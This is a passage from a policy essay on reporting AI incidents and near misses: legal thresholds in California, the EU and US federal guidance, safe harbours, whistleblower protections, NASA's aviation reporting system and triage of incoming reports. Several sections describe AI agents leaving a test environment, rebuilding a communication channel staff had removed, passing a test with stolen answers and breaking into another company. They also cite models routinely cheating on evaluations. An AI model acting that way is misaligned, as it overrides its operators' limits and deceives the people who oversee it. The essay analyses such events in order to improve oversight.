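| US federal guidance (voluntary) | "Significant uninstructed actions" by an agent that compromise its operator's limits | No | Defined separately |

Under the EU's rules, a developer that has only near misses has to keep track of them but doesn't have to report them to anyone. The Code mentions near misses three times, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. For example, developers must take near misses into account when they identify risks, and must reassess their whole safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. The European Commission's reporting template also asks about near misses linked to a serious incident, according to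 act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control near-miss" as an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so. If a hacker tricks an agent with hidden commands, they treat the agent as instructed, so its actions don't count as a control incident. The victim might see no difference between those actions and a control incident.

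### The Hugging Face attack, element by element

OpenAI's agents left a test environment in July and broke into another company's systems. Nobody died, and the financial damage was limited. The table shows how each definition applies to those facts.

| Definition | Element | Did the attack meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Theft of or tampering with a model, causing death or injury | No |
| | Harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) | No |
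| | Loss of control causing death or injury | Control failed, but nobody was hurt |
| | Deception of the developer to subvert its controls | Unclear |
| | Outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour | Probably |
| | Shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful |
| EU AI Act | Model on the EU market | Disputed |
| | One of the listed serious harms | Doubtful; harm to property is the nearest |
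| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | Yes |
| Federal guidance | Significant actions that nobody instructed | Yes |
| | Operator's limits compromised | Yes |

California officials told Mission Local that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold, which is unsurprising given the law's wording. Because no one was killed or injured, only the law's deception provision could apply, and all of its elements must be met. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, because the agents tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents may have used every available means to solve the task, without hiding anything. The test was meant to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, so it was probably not "designed to elicit" an attack on a real company.

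The last element is the hardest to satisfy. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control, so the attack was the right kind of event. But it was far too small, and someone would have to show that it made deaths or damage on a huge scale materially more likely. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need reports to judge such things. A developer that doesn't yet understand what its agents did can't say whether they were deceptive, so under this definition it may have no duty to tell anyone who could help find out.

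California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a wider trigger. It would have covered models that acted autonomously without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, thinks choosing a narrower law was a mistake. SB 1047 would not have required deception, but OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk. New York also dropped its earlier definition in favour of California's.

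### Reportable in Europe, this time

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) say in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the EU AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The attack fits the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches well. OpenAI has signed the Code, and it told the EU's AI Office about the attack.

The legal basis is weaker than that suggests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the attack probably fell outside the reporting duty, because the test was internal and the duty applies to providers of models on the market. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never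 released. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and the duty could have applied to it if it was already on the EU market in July, but the next incident may involve only unreleased models.

The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argued that the Act can't be read as leaving a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Uuk's reading seems closer to the purpose of the exemption, which protects experiments that stay inside a laboratory. But a company's lawyers will look at the wording, and the Commission would assess an incident only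 after they had decided whether to report it. In late November, the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The Act's requirement for how severe the harm must be may also exclude future cases. OpenAI filed a serious incident report about the German wiki, although nobody died, no critical infrastructure stopped working and, in Hennis's view, nothing obviously met the Act's definition. It filed no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems after a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew of that incident and was in contact with the company, and adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. A company may have good reasons for reporting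 one doubtful case and not another, but regulators shouldn't have to rely on its willingness to report more than the law requires.

A series of small events can go unreported if the threshold is applied to each event separately. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-linked group had used Claude for a large cyberattack by breaking the attack into tasks that each seemed harmless. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* argues that such an attack would not clearly be reportable under the EU's draft guidelines for high-risk systems, because the damage built up over many tasks. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved the related question of whether repeated occurrences of one failure count as one incident or many.

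### Why events that hurt nobody are useful

Serious accidents are rare, so anyone who waits for them learns slowly. Suppose that AI agents cause an average of one serious harm and 100 near misses a year, and that a new safeguard halves both. The chance of a year without serious harm would rise from 37 percent to 61 percent, so one such year would be weak evidence that the safeguard worked. A fall from 100 near misses to about 50 would be hard to explain by luck, provided people reported them as diligently as before.

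Near misses can also warn of a specific hazard. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no routine way to warn TWA's. In 1976 the US started a national system, run by NASA, for reporting such events confidentially.

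OpenAI had similar warnings. Küsters reports that OpenAI staff said in a talk that they had reset the agents' message board and closed the weaknesses that made it possible. A model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days, and the agents shared attack methods, which eventually led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Another developer would have wanted to know in early July that the obvious repair had failed.

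### Where the ratios come from

People who argue for near-miss reporting often cite a ratio of near misses to accidents. The best known comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. In 1969 Frank Bird, another insurance specialist, analysed about 1.75 million accidents from 297 companies and arrived at one serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. In 2000 the doctors Paul Barach and Stephen Small wrote in the BMJ that near misses in hospitals are 3 to 300 times as common as events that harm patients.

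These figures support the claim that near misses outnumber accidents, but not any particular ratio. Researchers have never located the records behind Heinrich's estimate. Bird counted near misses by interviewing workers, so his large sample of accident reports does not support the figure of 600. The hospital range is too wide to be much use for planning, since a regulator that sees ten harmful events a year might get 30 near-miss reports or 3,000. None of the ratios comes from AI, where one flawed model can produce the same near miss in thousands of places on the same day.

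The claim that near misses and accidents share causes is more important, and the evidence for it is mixed. In a study of more than 25,000 US mining sites, Yorio and Moore (2018) found that sites with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later. But before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, the site's personal injury rate had fallen. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the equipment involved had released flammable material in eight serious earlier incidents. Those incidents were much better warnings than the injury rate because they involved the same process that later failed.

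People can probably learn about worse break-ins from cases where an AI agent gains access to a forbidden system, but probably not from a chatbot's harmless factual errors. Counting both as "near misses" would make the total larger but less useful.

### Do broad duties bury the serious reports?

The Frontier Model Forum's warning that trivial reports would crowd out serious ones has some support from banking. US banks must report suspicious transactions and risk penalties if they miss one, so they have reason to report anything doubtful. They and other financial businesses, such as casinos and securities firms, filed about 4.6 million reports in fiscal year 2023. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4 percent of its reports. The group wants lighter duties for its members, and an investigator can find an old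 report useful without contacting the bank. Even so, this system would probably be a poor model for an office with a handful of staff.

Health care offers a less discouraging example. By the late 2010s the NHS in England was collecting around two million patient safety reports a year, most of them about events that caused no harm. Central staff could not examine them all closely, so they concentrated on deaths and severe harm. The serious reports were not lost, but the NHS missed much of what it could have learned from the rest.

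Aviation shows that a large volume of reports is manageable with enough expert readers. NASA's system receives roughly 100,000 confidential reports a year, and at least two analysts screen each one. This works because the analysts are former pilots, controllers and other specialists who quickly recognise an important report. Few people have comparable experience with AI, and many of them work for the developers.

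The number of AI reports would depend heavily on what had to be reported. Anthropic found three break-ins in about 141,000 test runs, and a regulator could easily handle three reports. If agents had also tried and failed to exceed their limits in one run per thousand, reporting those attempts would have added about 141 reports, or about 1,410 at one run per hundred. The true rate is not public, but it may not be small. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", in a passage that Arnold and Llerena quote.

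False alarms would add to this. Küsters observes that a suspicious sign in a model's written reasoning may be clear in one case but useless as an alert across millions of runs. Suppose a monitor checks a million runs, catches all 20 real escapes and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless runs. It raises about 1,020 alerts, of which about 2 percent are real. A law that required a report for every alert would pass that problem from the developer to the government. Requiring reports only after staff had confirmed an event would avoid most of the problem, but a developer could then put off confirming anything.

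The Forum's other concern is that mandatory reporting discourages voluntary sharing. Denmark's experience suggests that this depends on how reports are used. In 2001 Denmark required air traffic controllers to report near misses, but kept the reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law changed several things at once, though, and the protection may have mattered more than the duty to report.

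Voluntary systems can also reach high coverage. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US aviation authorities received reports of 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, though reporting was mainly voluntary. However, pilots have little reason to hide these collisions, while a company whose agent has taken over its own servers has more to lose by reporting it.

### A narrow duty with a voluntary channel

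European aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines and their staff must report events on a published list, including near collisions and runway incursions, even if nobody is hurt. They can report anything else through a voluntary system. US rules also require immediate notice of certain dangerous events, such as a fire in flight. Because these rules name specific events, a pilot can report an engine fire without first working out whether it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

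A list for AI could work the same way. It might include an agent entering an outside system without permission, an agent taking administrator-level control of its developer's systems, the theft of a model, and the return of a dangerous behaviour after a fix. OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that agents controlled one of its internal services would then have triggered a report. The list would also cover the attack itself, without anyone having to prove deception or lasting harm.

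Arnold and Llerena support something close to this. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in dangerous fields and failures of safety measures. Loss of control or deception would trigger a report, but a report could be required without either. This broad duty would require only a little information, with a higher threshold for more burdensome disclosures. They would also let regulators revise the scope, because an event that is surprising in 2026 may be well understood by 2028. This is sensible, but "unexpected" is a poor trigger by itself, since two engineers may have expected different things.

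When a safeguard blocks an attempt, the developer could include it in a periodic total instead of reporting it individually. Every three months, the developer might state how many runs it had checked, how many blocked attempts it had found and which safeguards had stopped them. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reporting partly because it takes less time and doesn't reward a company for rushing its assessment before a release. Totals leave out details that other developers need, so unusual cases would still have to go through a voluntary channel.

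Leaving too much to that channel would repeat the problem of 2026, because a company can decide that an odd result isn't interesting enough to share. On the present evidence, reporting should be mandatory for the most serious near misses. The Forum's objection is much stronger against reporting every blocked attempt than against reporting an agent that has taken control of a server.

### Data that would settle the threshold

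Sidhu and colleagues note that AI, unlike mature high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, so much of this argument rests on analogy. Developers could supply the most basic missing number, how many control incidents and near misses occur per million runs, by searching a sample of their logs under the federal definitions and publishing the results. They would also have to publish how many runs they checked, because a company that searches harder will find more.

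Investigators could then classify the faults behind the near misses, without knowing which near misses came before a serious incident, and check whether the same faults recurred in the harmful cases. If most did, near misses would deserve more of a regulator's attention. If the causes differed, as with the minor injuries at Texas City, a large collection of near misses would give false reassurance.

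A regulator could test whether a low threshold would overload its staff by accepting a wide range of reports for six months. It would record how many staff hours the reports took and how many led to a repair, a warning or an investigation. If 1,000 reports of blocked attempts led to two warnings and 50 reports of confirmed loss of control led to 20, the threshold should lie between those two kinds of incident.

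The effect on voluntary sharing is harder to measure because the exchanges are confidential. The Forum could give an auditor monthly totals of warnings from its members, starting well before a wider duty took effect. A lasting fall after that date would support the Forum's argument, especially if companies the law didn't cover kept sharing as before. But with only six companies in the pilot, a new safety director or an alarming incident could change the totals as much as the law did.

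## What makes people and companies willing to report

A reporting threshold has little effect if the people who know about an incident don't report it. Companies mainly fear lawsuits, employees fear losing their jobs, and outside researchers fear that a developer will cut off their access or sue them. A rule that reassures one of these groups may not reassure the others.

### When a written account ends up in court

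In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Confidential communications with lawyers and documents that a company prepared because it expected a lawsuit are usually exempt, but an investigation report may not be. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. Customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report because the bank would have needed much the same one for business reasons anyway. The bank had also given copies to about 50 employees and four regulators.

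A candid report on an AI incident could also help people suing the developer. Hoefer points out that it may reveal what failed, when the company discovered it, what engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. Someone trying to prove negligence has to establish much the same facts.

These fears grew in 2026 as courts became more willing to treat software as a product that can be defective. Besides the March verdict against Meta and Google, McGregor cites Character.AI's settlement over a teenager's suicide and a growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI. Developers whose agents break into other systems may also have to worry about criminal law. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, a commentary on the website of the legal research institute LawAI, urges prosecutors to test whether the main federal anti-hacking law covers such break-ins. It acknowledges that courts would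 first have to resolve hard questions about intent.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that good documentation lowers the legal exposure of responsible developers. For example, records showing that a company noticed a failure and repaired it within two days are evidence of reasonable care. There is some support for this in medicine. After the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters (Kachalia et al., 2010). Disclosure may not explain the whole drop, because the hospitals also offered money and claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time. Developers whose staff saw an alert and let the test continue also have much less reason to be reassured, since their records would show this.

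### What a safe harbour could cover

GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbours for early and candid reports, and a bill in Congress shows what one might look like. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Moran drafted in June, would give developers of designated models seven days to report dangerous behaviour to the Commerce Department. They would also have to report serious near misses that only luck had kept from becoming incidents.

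In return, nobody could use the report, or material the developer created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case, or demand either in discovery. Governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. But officials could still use it to prevent harm, and they could fine the developer up to $2 million a day for breaking the reporting rule. The developer would also remain liable for the incident if someone could prove the case with independent information.

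Suppose these rules applied to the pharmacy chatbot, and its developer reported that an engineer had noticed the unit error in March and had not fixed it. The sick child's parents could not obtain the report, but they could still demand the engineer's original email and the chatbot's logs, and question the engineer under oath. Similarly, a 2005 law protects the safety analyses that American hospitals send to specialist organisations, but patients can still use their own medical records in court.

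The bill's ban on using reports to regulate seems too broad. An official who learned of a serious flaw could respond to the immediate danger but might not be able to use the report to impose a lasting requirement on that developer. A narrower safe harbour could waive the penalty for an incident that a company reported promptly, but still let regulators act on what they learned. Neither version would bind foreign authorities, so an American safe harbour could not stop Australia, for instance, from investigating the breach of its Medicare portal.

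The EU offers much less protection. Under its Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the AI Office can still investigate. Herbosch suggests that the office could shield reporting companies from sanctions or, more modestly, announce that it will presume that companies that report all their incidents are acting in good faith. The second option would need only new guidance, but it would not protect companies from private lawsuits.

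### What immunity costs the victims

Immunity for the company can reduce how much victims recover. Suppose people harmed by an AI system have a $50 million claim. They have a 60 percent chance of winning with the company's report as evidence and a 20 percent chance without it. Excluding the report lowers the expected value of their claim from $30 million to $10 million.

Supporters of immunity can reply that the company would not have written a candid report without it. The victims would then have had a 20 percent chance anyway, and nobody else would have learned from the incident. This is a good argument for protecting voluntary reports, but it is less convincing when the law requires a report, because the company has to file something. Immunity is then justified only if it makes the reports more candid, and nobody has measured whether it does so for AI.

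Supporters of a safe harbour also point out that victims can still look for independent evidence. That helps only if victims know an AI system was involved and if the company has kept its logs. A safe harbour should therefore come with duties to preserve evidence and to notify the people affected.

The objection is weakest for near misses, where usually nobody has been hurt and there is no claim to block, so they would be a sensible place to start. When someone has been harmed, a government could waive its fines but leave victims' claims intact. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes pairing safe harbours with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. For voluntary schemes, it suggests that companies pay a deposit and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith.

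### What employees risk

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the outside safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company, and Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that they believe the company punished them for speaking out about safety. The public evidence does not settle who is right. Either way, other employees may conclude that talking to an outside safety researcher could get them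 fired.

Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter twenty House Democrats sent the company on 29 October. The letter, which cites *The New York Times*, says the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The employees were willing to report, but the executives did not act on the warning. The lawmakers asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

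Victims and outside researchers revealed several of the year's safety incidents at AI labs, so Nolan (2026) overstates the case in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* by arguing that the public currently hears of an incident only if the lab chooses to disclose it. The claim is much closer to the truth for problems that never leave the company.

Employees may also have signed agreements that stop them from speaking. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, at the risk of losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements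 kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and the dangers the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

### The whistleblower laws compared

| | California: SB 53 | EU: whistleblower rules | US: AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People with a working connection to the company, including contractors, shareholders and managers | Current and former employees and contractors |
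| For disclosing what | A "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's safety rules | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law involving AI, failures to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger", and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| To whom | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a fellow covered employee who can deal with the problem | The AI Office, among others | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague who can deal with the problem |
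| Confidentiality agreements | Companies cannot use them to block protected disclosures | Cannot remove workers' rights | Cannot remove workers' rights; nor can arbitration clauses |

SB 53 makes it easier for an employee to win a retaliation case. According to the text on FindLaw, the employee only has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and tell their directors about the disclosures every quarter.

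The law covers few people and a narrow set of dangers, though. In the San Francisco Public Press article *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, one critic says legislators "winnowed down" the provisions to certain people in certain parts of a company. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that contractors and outside evaluators are not protected, although developers often use contractors to attack and test their models. A risk that a model could kill 40 people would fall below the threshold for catastrophic risk. An employee who warned of it would be protected only if the company had also broken the law, under California's general whistleblower law, which covers all employees who report violations. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002 percent of the revenue of the smallest "large" developer, but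 a lawsuit by the employee could cost the company more.

SB 53 would probably not have protected a warning to Greenblatt, since outside researchers are not on its list of recipients. The federal bill also leaves them out, along with journalists. An AI company employee considering speaking up therefore has to choose the recipient carefully, perhaps without a lawyer.

The EU's channel is open to more people. Through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can send documents anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without revealing their names. The tool launched in late November 2025, according to Pingen (2026) in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Legal protection against retaliation covers reports about the AI Act only from 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. This protection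 depends on the national laws of EU countries, so it may be of little use to an employee fired in San Francisco.

The federal proposal would fill many of the gaps in SB 53. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* has no 50-death threshold for dangers, and it protects contractors. A worker who won a retaliation case would get the job back, double the lost pay, and compensation. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the Senate Judiciary Committee welcomed the backing of 22 groups and blamed restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements for discouraging disclosures. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

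### Testing a model without permission

A developer can't fire outside researchers, but they usually depend on an account that it can close. Many companies' terms of service forbid users from trying to get around a model's safeguards, which safety researchers often have to do. In early 2024 the artist Reid Southen tested whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce stills from films. Midjourney banned Southen's account and then two replacements.

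Lawsuits are rarer but frighten researchers more. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts from the platform for its research. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, after the group had spent months defending itself. Researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop private companies from suing. It also may not cover testing a chatbot for racial bias or bad medical advice, because those are not security flaws in the usual sense.

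In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, they would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, they would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension, for instance by letting universities vouch for them or by offering an independent appeal. The technical safe harbour may matter more in practice, because a company can close an account in minutes without going to court.

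Such promises would have to exclude people who call themselves researchers after causing damage. Reasonable conditions might include reporting promptly, not accessing other people's data and not publishing dangerous details before the problem is fixed. A developer also cannot give permission on behalf of others. If a researcher testing an agent lets it access a bank's website, the developer may agree not to sue, but the bank still can.

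Some tests need an exception in criminal law. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers check whether AI models can produce images of child sexual abuse, work that could otherwise get them prosecuted. This would protect approved organisations but not a member of the public who finds the same flaw by accident.

### Fifty years of confidential reports from pilots

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the main precedent for reducing the fear of reporting. It began in April 1976, after the TWA crash near Dulles, which followed a failure to share a warning. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had set up a reporting programme in 1975 but asked NASA to run it. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes the FAA's reason, which was that its enforcement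 role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA helps pay for the system and offers protection from penalties, while NASA receives the reports.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the process. Suppose a pilot misunderstands an instruction and climbs 500 feet too high.

1. The pilot sends NASA a report within ten days, with a name and address on a separate strip.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days and may phone the pilot with questions.
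3. NASA returns the strip as proof of filing, removes identifying details from its records and destroys the original report.
4. If the report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an anonymous alert to an organisation that can fix it.
5. If the FAA learns of the error from radar, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But the pilot can produce the strip and avoid a fine or suspension.

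The FAA waives the penalty only if the violation was inadvertent and it has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Accidents, crimes and cases that reveal a lack of competence do not qualify. The waiver covers only FAA penalties, so an injured passenger can still sue, and an airline can still discipline a pilot whose mistake it discovers on its own. ASRS is therefore a good precedent for waiving a regulator's fines but a poor one for giving companies immunity from lawsuits.

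Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System rose from about 400 a month in its early years to 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at more than 2.3 million. NASA had also issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a confusing pavement marking. NASA says the reports also contributed to a 1981 rule against distracting pilots during critical parts of a flight.

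These examples show that reports led to repairs, but not how many crashes the system prevented. NASA itself calls that number "unknowable". Flying became safer for many other reasons over the same 50 years. For instance, the TWA crash also led the FAA to require devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

Voluntary reports cannot measure how common a danger is. Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fell by 39 percent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights, but this does not mean that each flight became safer. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots filed 53 percent of reports and controllers filed 3 percent. Controllers also have their own reporting programme, so these shares are weak evidence of who makes more mistakes. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports. An investigator can use them to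 decide where to look, but needs other data to estimate a rate.

### Which parts would work for AI

An AI scheme could copy ASRS's proof of filing, its ten-day deadline and NASA's independence from the regulator. The ten days start when people learn of a violation or should have learned of it. The same rule would deny protection to a developer that avoided looking at its own logs.

Removing names from reports would work much less well in AI because there are so few developers. Anyone who follows AI would recognise OpenAI in an anonymous report about agents sending messages on a German wiki. Analysts could instead describe only the general failure, such as agents rebuilding a channel that staff had removed, and publish several cases together a few months later. Other developers would still know what to search for. But the employer would probably recognise the incident and could guess which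 of a few employees had reported it, so an AI scheme would have to rely more on rules against retaliation and on limits to how others may use a report.

American rail freight is a closer comparison because a few large companies dominate it. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for rail workers, with the Federal Railroad Administration. The seven largest freight railways promised to join after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. Almost a year passed before the first of them, Norfolk Southern, started a trial with about 1,000 workers. Companies and unions had disagreed over when a railway could still discipline someone who had filed a report. AI developers and their staff would probably have the same disagreement, so that rule should be settled before a pilot programme opens.

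A pilot for AI would have to show that people reported more of what they knew. Suppose four developers took part for a year, with protection for reports of near misses in training and testing. An auditor would search samples of their logs from before and during the pilot for near misses and check how many had been reported. If the companies had reported 10 of 50 near misses in the first sample and 35 of 50 in the second, the share would have risen from 20 to 70 percent. The number of reports alone would be misleading, because a company that ran more agents would probably have more near misses to report.

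The auditor should also check whether the reports explained causes well enough for another developer to find the same fault. Outsiders could try to identify the companies and employees involved from the anonymised versions. If they often succeeded, the scheme could not honestly promise anonymity. The organisers would need to record any retaliation and any victim who lost access to evidence because of the safe harbour. The effect on victims could take years to appear in court, which is another reason to begin with near misses.

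## What happens to a report after it arrives

An incident report is useful only if somebody reads it, works out what went wrong and gets the problem fixed. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a legal duty to report doesn't provide anyone to do this work. Companies can fail at it too. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI admitted some of the early signs it saw could have led it to respond sooner.

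Officials also need the legal power to act. A month after introducing the AI Incident Reporting Act, Representative Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The second bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Moran's co-sponsor, says the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm. Officials would still have to identify which reports called for such an order.

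### Which reports to handle first

In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) simulated an office that receives more reports than it can handle. They expect this to happen to AI supervisors, as it often has to European authorities that handle privacy complaints. The number of incidents in the OECD's news-based monitor rose from about 20 a month in 2018 to a peak of 844 in early 2024, though part of that rise may reflect greater press interest.

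The simulated office receives community reports from ordinary users, crowdsourced reports from organised public tests of AI models, and expert reports from specialists. The researchers chose an average number of reports a month for each source and a range for how much work each report takes. The last two columns follow from those choices.

| Source | Reports a month | Share of reports | Average work per report (units) | Share of expected work |
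|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 25 | 59.5% | 5.1 | 35.1% |
| Crowdsourced | 12 | 28.6% | 8.8 | 29.4% |
| Expert | 5 | 11.9% | 25.7 | 35.5% |

Experts send 12 percent of the reports but create about 35 percent of the work, roughly as much as all ordinary users together. The office can do half of the incoming work. It watches reports come in for three months, then handles them for a year under one of four policies: first come, first served; random order; highest priority first; or priority combined with variety, which gives some preference to kinds of risk the office would otherwise neglect.

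Under the last two policies, each report gets a priority score:

p = log(1 + a·d)

Here *a* is accessibility, a number from 0 to 1 measuring how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem, and *d* is the damage it could do. The logarithm keeps a few extreme cases from dominating the ranking.

Suppose a parent reports the pharmacy chatbot's unit error. Many people could run into it, so its accessibility, *a*, is 0.7, and its potential damage is 150. The score is log(1 + 105), or about 4.7. An expert reports an obscure way to switch off a model's safeguards, with an accessibility of 0.3 and a potential damage of 1,000. The score is log(1 + 300), or about 5.7, so the office handles the expert's report first.

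Cebrian and colleagues ran 100 simulations of each policy. The last column of the table divides the average damage by the average work.

| Policy | Average potential damage of handled reports | Average score | Average work per report | Damage addressed per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | 3.25 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random order | 205 | 3.22 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 4.81 | 11.2 | 50 |
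| Priority with variety | 458 | 4.54 | 9.7 | 47 |

Handling the highest-priority reports first roughly tripled the potential damage of the average report handled, compared with taking reports as they came. But those reports took more work, so the office handled fewer. If it had capacity for half the expected work, it would handle about 16 of each month's 42 reports instead of 21. Adding variety seems to have had little effect, lowering the damage addressed per unit of work only from 50 to 47. That difference is probably too small to mean anything, because the first two policies differ by more even though both ignore the score.

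These numbers depend heavily on assumed inputs, which the researchers chose to resemble earlier studies of reporting, not from the records of a working AI office. They assumed that expert reports concern much greater damage than community reports. The scale for expert damage is five times the scale for community damage in the main text, but only two and a half times in the supplement. The priority policies favour expert reports largely because of that assumption. The researchers also assumed that experts never report privacy problems, misinformation or bias, so an office that favours experts will tend to neglect those problems.

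It takes fewer assumptions to show that an office that can do only half the work its reports require will build up a backlog whatever order it handles them in, and that sorting only determines which reports wait.

The scoring formula also leaves out the work each report takes, which a real office should consider. The average expert report takes as much work as five community reports. In the pharmacy example, the product *a·d* is 300 for the expert's report but a total of 525 for five reports like the parent's. If those five reports concerned separate problems, the office could do more good by handling them first.

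Ranking reports one at a time also misses repetition. If 30 parents report the same unit error, each report still scores 4.7 and waits behind the expert's. If officials grouped the reports and added up the damage, the group would score about 8.1 and go to the front. An office should therefore look for duplicates before it ranks reports.

### When people give up reporting

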